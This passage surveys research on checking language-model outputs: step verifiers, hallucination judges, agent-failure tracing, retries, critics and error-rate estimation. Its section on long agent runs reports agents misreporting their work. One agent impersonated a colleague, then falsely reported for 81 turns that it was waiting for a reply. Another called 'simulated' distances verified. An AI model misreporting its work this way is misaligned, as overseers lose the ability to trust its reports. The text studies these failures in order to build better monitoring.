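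As in the call-centre study, the same function triggers corrections and scores the result. This matters less here because a system with two databases breaks the "exactly one" rule by definition. But the checker can't determine whether a permitted choice suits the project. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much larger model, broke no rules in any case, but its precision was 0.72, compared with 0.94 for Llama. It apparently chose more features that the projects did not call for, though only three projects had a hand-made answer key.

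Someone also has to write the rules, and Ibrahim's lists had 28 to 98 requirements for each type of software. A shop could write rules for refunds, such as "no payment without an eligibility check", but not for every question a customer might ask.

### Can models find the first wrong step in an argument?

A long mathematical solution usually has no source document to compare it with. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, give an example from an olympiad problem. The solution claimed that, apart from r = 1, every root of this equation has an absolute value below 1:

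rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0

For k = 2, the left side is r² + r − 2 = (r − 1)(r + 2), so r = −2 is also a root. The next part of the proof relied on the false claim. A validator that checked only whether each later line followed from the one before would miss the error.

The example comes from *Hard2Verify*, the October 2025 benchmark of very hard problems. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps. In one test, the verifier has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score is a "balanced F1", the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions that the verifier passes and the share of faulty solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step.

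GPT-5 scored 69.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model, meaning it was trained to score the steps of a solution. It scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older benchmark with easier problems, but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. The subject and the task were the same, so harder problems and stronger primary models were enough to halve its score.

Weak verifiers mostly failed by approving almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced F1 of 2.5 and a balanced accuracy of 49.4, which together imply that it passed about 98 per cent of the sound solutions and found the first error in about 1 per cent of the faulty ones.

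Wang and colleagues tested newer models on the same solutions in August 2026, but asked them to find all the wrong steps. GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 had 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 69.5. Claude was right about 82 per cent of the steps it flagged, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps. The researchers also had three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b judge each solution separately, then combined their findings. This panel beat Claude, and it beat Gemini by 12 points, which would put it slightly behind GPT-5.4.

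#### Unfamiliar problem types

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verifiers that work on mathematics also work on science and logic. Its 3,595 solutions come from 15 models and cover four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. The verifier again has to find the first wrong step. The table gives the balanced F1, with ProcessBench for comparison.

| Verifier | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Computer science | Deductive logic | Average of the nine fields |
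|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 69.4 | 48.3 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 58.5 | 44.9 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 57.0 | 35.2 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 80.1 | 62.3 | 43.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 46.2 | 36.7 | 37.4 |

Every verifier did worse outside mathematics, and the specialised one dropped the most. It scored within two points of DeepSeek-V3.2 on mathematics but 18 points below it in the other fields, so a company that tested the two only on mathematics would not find out how large the gap is elsewhere.

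The change of subject may not explain the whole drop. Solutions in *LSR-Ben* average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, so a verifier has more chances to pick the wrong step. Some labels are also uncertain, since all three annotators agreed on only 76 per cent of the solutions.

With reasoning off, GPT-5.5's more common mistake was flagging a sound step before the real error, which it did in 42 per cent of the faulty solutions. It missed the real error in 18 per cent, so it found the right step in about 40 per cent. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B more often missed the error (57 per cent) than flagged a step too early (17 per cent).

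The computer science questions come from exams and do not require the verifier to check whole programs. The closest evidence on code is the test by Min and colleagues, whose mathematics detector did much worse on programs. OpenHalDet's reasoning datasets label whole answers, so they can't be used to test whether a detector finds the step that contains the error.

#### Proof checkers and unit tests

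For formal proofs and code, ordinary software can give stronger evidence than a model's verdict. Lean, for example, is a language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, and a language model may help with that.

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A failure shows that the program didn't produce the expected result, regardless of a validator's verdict on the code. But a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs that weren't tested. For example, a refund calculator could give the right answer for purchases made 10 and 40 days ago and still wrongly reject one made exactly 30 days ago.

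These tools don't help with most arguments in ordinary prose, such as those in a legal opinion, though software can sometimes check a single step. For example, substituting k = 2 and r = −2 into the equation above refutes the false claim.

### How do errors carry through a conversation?

Suppose the refund assistant wrongly tells a customer in its first reply that the limit is 45 days. Two turns later the customer asks for a return label, and the assistant writes, "You're within the 45-day limit, so here is your label." If the validator treats the whole conversation as evidence, it will find support for the "45-day limit" in the assistant's earlier mistake. The validator's instructions therefore need to separate evidence, such as the policy and tool results, from the assistant's earlier claims.

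Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, studied such conversations with 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and code. After each of the first two replies, another language model wrote a natural follow-up question, so every conversation had three turns. The primary model had to cite a source for each factual claim. Outside the coding questions, an automatic judge checked the citations as follows:

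1. It extracts claims that come with a source.
2. It searches the web up to five times, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads full pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.
5. If it can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that runs its own web search.

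In one hallucinated claim, a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but wrongly described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers must not change over time. A check that only confirmed that the paper exists would have passed this claim.

Code rarely comes with citations, so the judge checks each coding reply as a whole for packages, imports and functions that do not exist.

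#### The primary models' error rates

The next figures measure the models that wrote the replies. Each is the percentage of claims that were hallucinated (for code, the percentage of replies), averaged across the four fields.

| Primary model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 53.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Error rates rose in later turns for law, research and medicine. On the research questions, between 4 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared in later replies, depending on the model. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models build on their own mistakes. The repeated references support this, but error rates may also have risen because the follow-up questions were harder. A clearer test would be to correct the first reply in half of the conversations and compare later error rates between the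 two halves.

In coding, the error rate fell with each turn, so later turns are not always riskier. The researchers suggest that coding conversations start with a broad request and narrow to a specific fix, which leaves less room for invented functions.

#### The judge's accuracy

To test the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The table shows the percentage of the time each pair of verdicts agreed. SAFE is an earlier automatic verifier that reads only the short extracts in search results.

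| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| *HalluHard*'s judge with the people | 97.0 | 87.9 |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the people | 98.0 | 84.9 |
| SAFE with the people | 94.0 | 81.8 |

The judge agreed with people about whether the source supports the claim more often than the other two systems did, but less often than people agreed with each other. Its agreement rate was 87.9 per cent on about 120 claims, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 81 to 93 per cent, so its lead over SAFE is uncertain. Many of the disagreements were about how literally a source has to state a claim.

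Agreement also does not measure the judge's sensitivity or specificity. In a separate check on law, a person agreed with 86 per cent of the judge's verdicts on support, but had seen the verdicts first, which may have raised the figure. Neither check covered medicine or code.

The judge's mistakes affect the primary models' scores too. If it were right about 88 per cent of both supported and unsupported claims, a model with a true error rate of 30 per cent would appear to have one of about 35 per cent:

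0.88 × 30% + 0.12 × 70% = 34.8%

### Where do errors enter long agent runs?

Errors can persist for much longer when an agent works alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report matched the one before, so a validator would have had to check the original message to find the error.

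The November 2026 study traced the errors in 95 failed runs by several multi-agent systems. Nearly all the runs came from a public collection of question-answering tasks. In that collection, the typical error entered 18 per cent of the way through the run and became visible after about another two thirds of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42 per cent of the original errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26 per cent were invented facts or results.

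In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of these no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the problem and carried on, like one that noted its distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified. In 29 runs something flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief.

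The researchers then considered which checks could have detected each error and acted on it. More than one check could apply to the same run.

| Check | Runs within reach | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent ignored | 74% | Compares the reply with the policy page that the agent opened |
| A fixed record of the task and its limits | 67% | Shows that the customer asked for a refund, not an exchange |
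| Checking beliefs against the real system | 43% | Reads the order record before confirming the refund |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | Calls a person after three identical attempts |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | Rejects "45 days" because no document supports it |

Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

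Some failures came from the software around the agents. In 25 of the 58 runs by one system in the main collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and a script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A simple check of the log would detect this without evaluating the answer.

The percentages in the table are estimates of what each check could reach, because nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. Claude, a language model, did the annotation. In 59 per cent of the 88 runs with human labels, it placed the start of the error within one step of the human-labelled decisive step, though the two labels are defined slightly differently.

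A judge may also miss an error it could have caught. In most of AgentHallu's hallucinated runs, even the best model failed to find the step that caused the hallucination. All 95 runs had failed, so the study could not measure how often these checks would interrupt a run that was going well.

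## Does adding a validator improve the answers people receive?

A validator is worth having if it reduces errors in the released answers, and if the errors it prevents would have done more harm than it does by delaying or damaging correct answers. Its sensitivity and specificity, along with the base rate of errors, determine how many errors get through. The harm to correct answers also depends on what the system does with a flagged answer, which fewer studies have measured.

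### How many wrong answers still get through?

Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. A share p(1 − s) of all answers is wrong but passes, and a share (1 − p)c is sound and passes. If the system withholds every flagged answer, the error rate among the released ones is:

released error rate = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

The table applies this to 1,000 answers and a validator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

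| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before checking | 20 | 300 |
| Wrong answers released | 4 | 60 |
| Sound answers withheld | 49 | 35 |
| Errors among released answers | 0.43% | 8.3% |
| Flags that are right | 25% | 87% |

The validator stops four fifths of the errors in both cases. When the base rate of errors is low, three quarters of its flags are false alarms, but the released answers are very reliable. When the base rate is high, most of its flags are correct, but one in 12 released answers is wrong.

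When 2 per cent of answers are wrong, the shop withholds about three correct answers for every error it stops. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, concludes that such checking is worthwhile only where errors are common or people review the flags. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on the stakes, since a hospital might accept three unnecessary reviews to stop one wrong dose.

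A second model can also review the flags. In tests of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, *MAM-AI* (2026) used a detector with a precision of only 36 to 57 per cent and had GPT-5 reread every answer the detector flagged. This removes false alarms, but it can't catch errors that the detector missed.

### What do retries change?

Many systems ask the primary model for a new answer when the validator flags the first. If every attempt is independent and has the same p, s and c, this leaves the released error rate unchanged. Let a be the chance that an attempt passes:

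a = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

After k attempts, the chances of having released a wrong answer and of having released any answer are:

wrong = p(1 − s) × [1 + (1 − a) + … + (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹]

any = a × [1 + (1 − a) + … + (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹]

Retrying when the validator rejects an answer gives more customers an answer, but it doesn't change the share of released answers that are wrong. If 30 per cent of the model's answers are wrong before validation, 725 of 1,000 customers receive an answer after a single attempt and 979 after up to three. The error rate is 8.3 per cent in both cases, so the number of wrong answers released rises from 60 to 81.

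*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same limit for programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. More attempts can't lower the chance that a wrong program passes. Once the researchers counted the harm from wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

In practice, repeated attempts at a question are seldom independent. Suppose the primary model always gets the same 30 per cent of questions wrong. If the validator's verdict on a given mistake never changes, it keeps blocking the mistakes it recognises, and retrying doesn't help. If its verdict varies, each retry gives the same mistake another chance to pass. The chance of blocking it three times in a row is only 51 per cent (0.8³), while almost every correct answer eventually passes. The released error rate then rises from 8.3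 to 17.3 per cent, or from 0.43 to 0.99 per cent if the model gets only 2 per cent of questions wrong. This could easily happen with a validator like the one in the cardiology pipeline, where a single run caught only about half as many hallucinations as three runs together.

Programming tests suggest that models often repeat their mistakes. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) tested 16 models five times each on 99 problems. It measured the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between problems rather than between runs. The median was 0.74 or 0.77, depending on the prompt, so on most problems a model either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. In *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), one coding system solved 76.1 per cent of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three. If the attempts had been independent, it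 would have solved 98.6 per cent within three.

Changing the primary model between attempts may not help much either, because models make some of the same mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), when two models both failed on the same series of coding requests, they first failed at the same request 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 5.4 per cent expected by chance.

### What happened when systems acted on the verdicts?

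Huang and Mueller (2025), in *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, tested a product of their own company, Cleanlab, on τ²-Bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. GPT-4.1-mini gave each message and tool call a trust score before it took effect. The agents ran on GPT-5 in one test and GPT-4.1-mini in another.

In one version, the system transferred the conversation to a person when the score was low. In the other, the agent read why the score was low and rewrote the message, and the system used the new message only if it scored higher. One customer wanted to exchange an item for a wool overcoat or a peacoat, but the agent tried to look up a fleece jacket. The rewritten message told the customer that no coats were available.

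Cleanlab reports that failure rates fell by up to 50 per cent. This is the largest relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 40 to 20 per cent or from 4 to 2 per cent. In the version with human support, the figure also covers only the conversations that were not passed to staff. For example, if an agent would fail in 200 of 1,000 conversations, and the system passes 300 to staff, including 130 of those failures, the agent fails in 70 of the remaining 700. Its failure rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, but staff have to handle 300 conversations, 170 of which the agent would have completed correctly.

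The article describes the scoring as low-latency but gives no time. It also reports that lower thresholds reduced failures more, although under its own rule a lower threshold would send fewer conversations to staff. A company would need to repeat the test to learn how much delay and staff work the improvement involves.

#### Using the checks to rewrite prompts

In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) used validation to improve an agent between runs. They applied 15 checks to the logs of CUGA, an IBM agent for business tasks, and rewrote its prompts to remove the faults they found, such as worked examples that contradicted the instructions and field names that did not match. This approach adds no delay to live replies.

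They then tested the new prompts on 204 tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The table gives the average success rate over repeated attempts and the number of tasks the agent gained or lost in a separate before-and-after comparison.

| Model | Success before | Success after | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 45% | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 35% | 12 | 4 |
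| Mistral Medium (May 2025) | 30% | 34% | 8 | 2 |

The gains are small, and for Llama and Mistral the net gain could be due to chance. The study also didn't compare these prompts with ones that engineers had revised without the tools. Its checks reported issues at rates of 64 to 88 per cent, and many of these issues were too minor to make a task fail. Engineers can use these reports to look for patterns, but a live validator that blocked every reported issue would stop most of the agent's work.

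#### Repairing a run before the user sees the result

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, August 2026) reports a larger gain from checks written in ordinary code. The agent, a small Qwen2.5 model, had to gather figures with tools and calculate a total. The code recalculated the total from the tool results and checked whether the agent had made every required tool call.

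Without repair, 63 of 120 runs were right (52 per cent). The checks flagged 55 of the 57 wrong runs and none of the right ones. The system returned each flagged run to its last fact-gathering step, and the agent continued from there. Dubey compared several messages that the agent could receive at that point:

| Message to the agent | Wrong runs repaired | Extra model calls per repair |
|---|---|---|
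| None, just a fresh attempt | 16% | 14.7 |
| A request to check again | 36% | 5.8 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 6.4 |
| The failed check and the values involved | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

Naming the failed check raised the overall success rate to 73 per cent and added about one model call per run. Messages with values repaired fewer runs, even though nearly half of them contained the correct total, so being given the answer doesn't explain the improvement. Only the result for naming the check remained significant after a correction for testing five messages.

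The checks also raised no false alarms on 64 sound runs in a later test. Combined with the first 63 sound runs, this puts the true false-alarm rate below about 2.3 per cent for this kind of task. The method suits calculations such as a refund of £80 less £5 postage, but most free-text answers have no total to recalculate. After repair, 32 runs were still wrong, and the success rate doesn't show how many of these the checks would still have stopped.

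Dubey also tested a language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 55 per cent of the failures and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the sound cases. An earlier simulation in the same study had assumed rates of 90 and 2 per cent. In that simulation, consulting the judge only about suspicious steps caught 82 per cent as many failures as consulting it at every step. With the measured rates, this figure fell to 43 per cent.

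#### Guided retries after a failure

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, tested repair on 261 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, using the model Qwen3.7-max. It failed 123 of them at first. The researchers then allowed up to three more attempts with different kinds of help:

| Help between attempts | Failed tasks repaired | Tokens per failed task | Minutes per failed task |
|---|---|---|---|
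| None | 53 (43%) | 1.38 million | 16.3 |
| A description of how the result was wrong | 48 (39%) | 1.39 million | 13.2 |
| A diagnosis of the decision that caused the failure | 74 (60%) | 1.15 million | 13.5 |
| The diagnosis, with reminders during the run | 85 (69%) | 1.20 million | 15.6 |

Reminders helped because, without them, the agent gradually stopped following the diagnosis. When it received the diagnosis only at the start, 71 per cent of runs were still following it at the fifth tool call and about half at the thirteenth. These repairs are far too slow for live chat, though they might suit a refund request that can wait.

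The unguided retries also suggest that the agent tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. It succeeded on 72 per cent of its first attempts at the airline tasks. If each retry had independently succeeded at that rate, three retries would have repaired 98 per cent of the failures, but they repaired only 57 per cent. Some of the recorded failures may be due to faults in the test, since Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench reports problems with the grading or wording of 24 of its 50 airline tasks.

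The benchmark identified the failed runs for the repair system, so the experiment could not measure how much repair would harm successful ones. A live system would have to rely on a validator, which would miss some failures and send some successful runs for repair.

### When does acting on a flag do more harm than good?

A validator can improve results overall and still reject some correct ones. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), feedback from a verifier raised agents' success rates by five percentage points on a web-browsing benchmark and by two on a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. But in one task, where the user would have accepted a result from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, the verifier rejected a correct result because it required the cheapest option across both states.

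Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this trade-off by running the same tasks with and without a critic, a model that predicts failure and interrupts the agent. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that it rescues and d the share of successes that it spoils:

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

The critic therefore helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

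Their critic predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but when it interrupted an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1, the success rate on questions that needed several facts fell from 64 to 38 per cent. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent would have succeeded straight away.

Poor prediction does not explain most of the damage. On the same questions, a Qwen3-8B agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time when left alone, 51 per cent when the critic interrupted it and 49 per cent when it was interrupted equally often at random. The researchers estimate that a perfect critic would add only 4 to 8 percentage points across the three agents they tested, while choosing perfectly between two finished runs would add 7 to 11.

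Interruptions did help on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks that the Qwen3-8B agent nearly always failed. In a pilot with 50 tasks, 89 per cent failed without the critic, which rescued 12 per cent of the failures and spoiled 56 per cent of the successes. The break-even failure rate was 82 per cent, so the formula predicted a gain:

0.89 × 12% − 0.11 × 56% = 4.5 percentage points

The best gain on the full set of 202 tasks was 2.8 points. A 50-task pilot is useful for spotting severe harm, but this one gave a rough estimate of d because only about five tasks succeeded in each run without the critic.

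Correcting text involves the same trade-off. Masimov and colleagues followed 59 distinct hallucinated claims in the cardiology pipeline. The system fully corrected 38 of them, but it also turned 15 correct claims into errors. In 85 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the search setting, the validator flagged no problems by the end of the loop. As in the call-centre study, this shows only that the answer passed the system's own check. Some claims passed because the system had made them vaguer, including 11 that other medical sources supported.

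The pipeline in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* edited 98.1 per cent of the answers human annotators had marked as hallucinated, but also 83.5 per cent of those they had marked as clean. Some of the edits to "clean" answers may have removed errors the annotators missed, so it is unknown how much the pipeline harmed correct answers.

### How can a team test whether a published score applies?

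A team can start by running the validator on live traffic without letting it block or change any answers. People then label a random sample of the answers it passed and another of those it flagged, without seeing its verdicts. Labelling only the flagged answers would measure the validator's precision but not how many hallucinations it missed.

Suppose a team checks 300 randomly chosen answers that the validator passed and finds no errors. If 1 per cent of all passed answers were wrong, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, so the team can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. For other sample sizes with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

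Finding no errors in 300 passed answers is reassuring about the released answers but is weaker evidence of the validator's sensitivity. If the validator flagged 650 of last month's 10,000 replies, and 50 of 200 labelled flags were right, it caught about 163 errors. Up to about 93 more could remain among the 9,350 answers it passed. Even ignoring the uncertainty in the 163, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 64 to 100 per cent. The team could narrow this range by labelling more of the passed answers with high risk scores, where misses are more likely, and weighting the results to match normal traffic.

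The team should also report results by task and answer length. If only 30 of the 300 passed answers are long and the team finds no errors in them, the error rate for long answers could still be almost 10 per cent. Rare but important groups of answers need extra samples.

The labelled sample can then be used to reset the threshold. *EduGuard* (2026), which tested a programming tutor, found that removing the verifier nearly doubled hallucinations. Its strictest threshold rejected too many acceptable answers, while a looser one let through more unsupported claims. If the risk score is an accurate probability, the best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake:

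threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If releasing a wrong answer costs a shop 20 times as much as a needless review, the shop should flag any answer with more than a 1/21 chance (about 5 per cent) of being wrong. It should choose the threshold using one part of the sample and test it on the rest.

Setting a new threshold is sometimes not enough to make a monitor work on a different model. Dubey built a statistical monitor from one model's runs and applied it to another model. It gave false alarms on 75 per cent of sound runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing. Rebuilding it with the second model's runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

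If these tests go well, the team can turn the validator on for a random half of conversations. Comparing the two halves would show how many wrong answers customers received, how many correct answers the system withheld or made worse, and how much longer customers waited.

### Can the flag rate show how many answers are wrong?

A company might want to track its primary model's error rate without labelling new answers every week. The share of answers that the validator flags, q, includes both real errors and false alarms:

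q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives an estimate of the true error rate:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. For a validator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, a flag rate of 6.5 per cent corresponds to an error rate of 2 per cent:

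(0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction still works when the base rate changes, if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The table shows what happens if those two rates change but the company keeps using the old values.

| What changes | True error rate | Flag rate | Estimated error rate |
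|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 6.5% | 2% |
| Errors become more common | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.60 | 2% | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Specificity falls to 0.90 | 2% | 11.4% | 8.5% |

The fall in specificity has the largest effect because 98 per cent of the answers are sound. The company would think its primary model had become four times as error-prone, when only the validator's accuracy had changed.

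A validator's error rates can change when the primary model changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged biology answers from two small models. It accepted 98.8 per cent of the right answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 74.6 per cent of those from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's true error rate was 23.4 per cent, and the judge's raw verdicts gave an estimate of 30.1 per cent. Correcting that estimate with the rates measured on Qwen's answers raised it to 75.6 per cent, which was far less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. The correction magnified the mismatch between the two models because it divides by s + c − 1, where s is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and c is the share of right answers it accepts. For Qwen's answers, this divisor was only 0.38.

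Another method, PPI++, uses labelled answers from the model being assessed. It starts with the error rate in the labelled sample, then adjusts it according to how often the judge flags the labelled and unlabelled answers. It estimated Gemma's error rate at 19.3 per cent, much closer to the true rate.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can be imprecise even when nothing has shifted, because the company has to estimate specificity from a sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points, and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. In the labelled sample, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 97 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 91 to 99. The researchers included this uncertainty in their results and stated their assumption that GPT-5.4's error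 rates were the same for all pairs.

When errors are rare, labelling answers directly may take less work than correcting the validator's estimate. If the shop's true error rate is 2 per cent and it measures its validator's specificity on 200 sound answers, the corrected estimate would have a margin of about four percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish 2 per cent from zero. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,100 labelled sound answers. Labelling a random sample of all answers and counting the errors would achieve the same margin with about 750.
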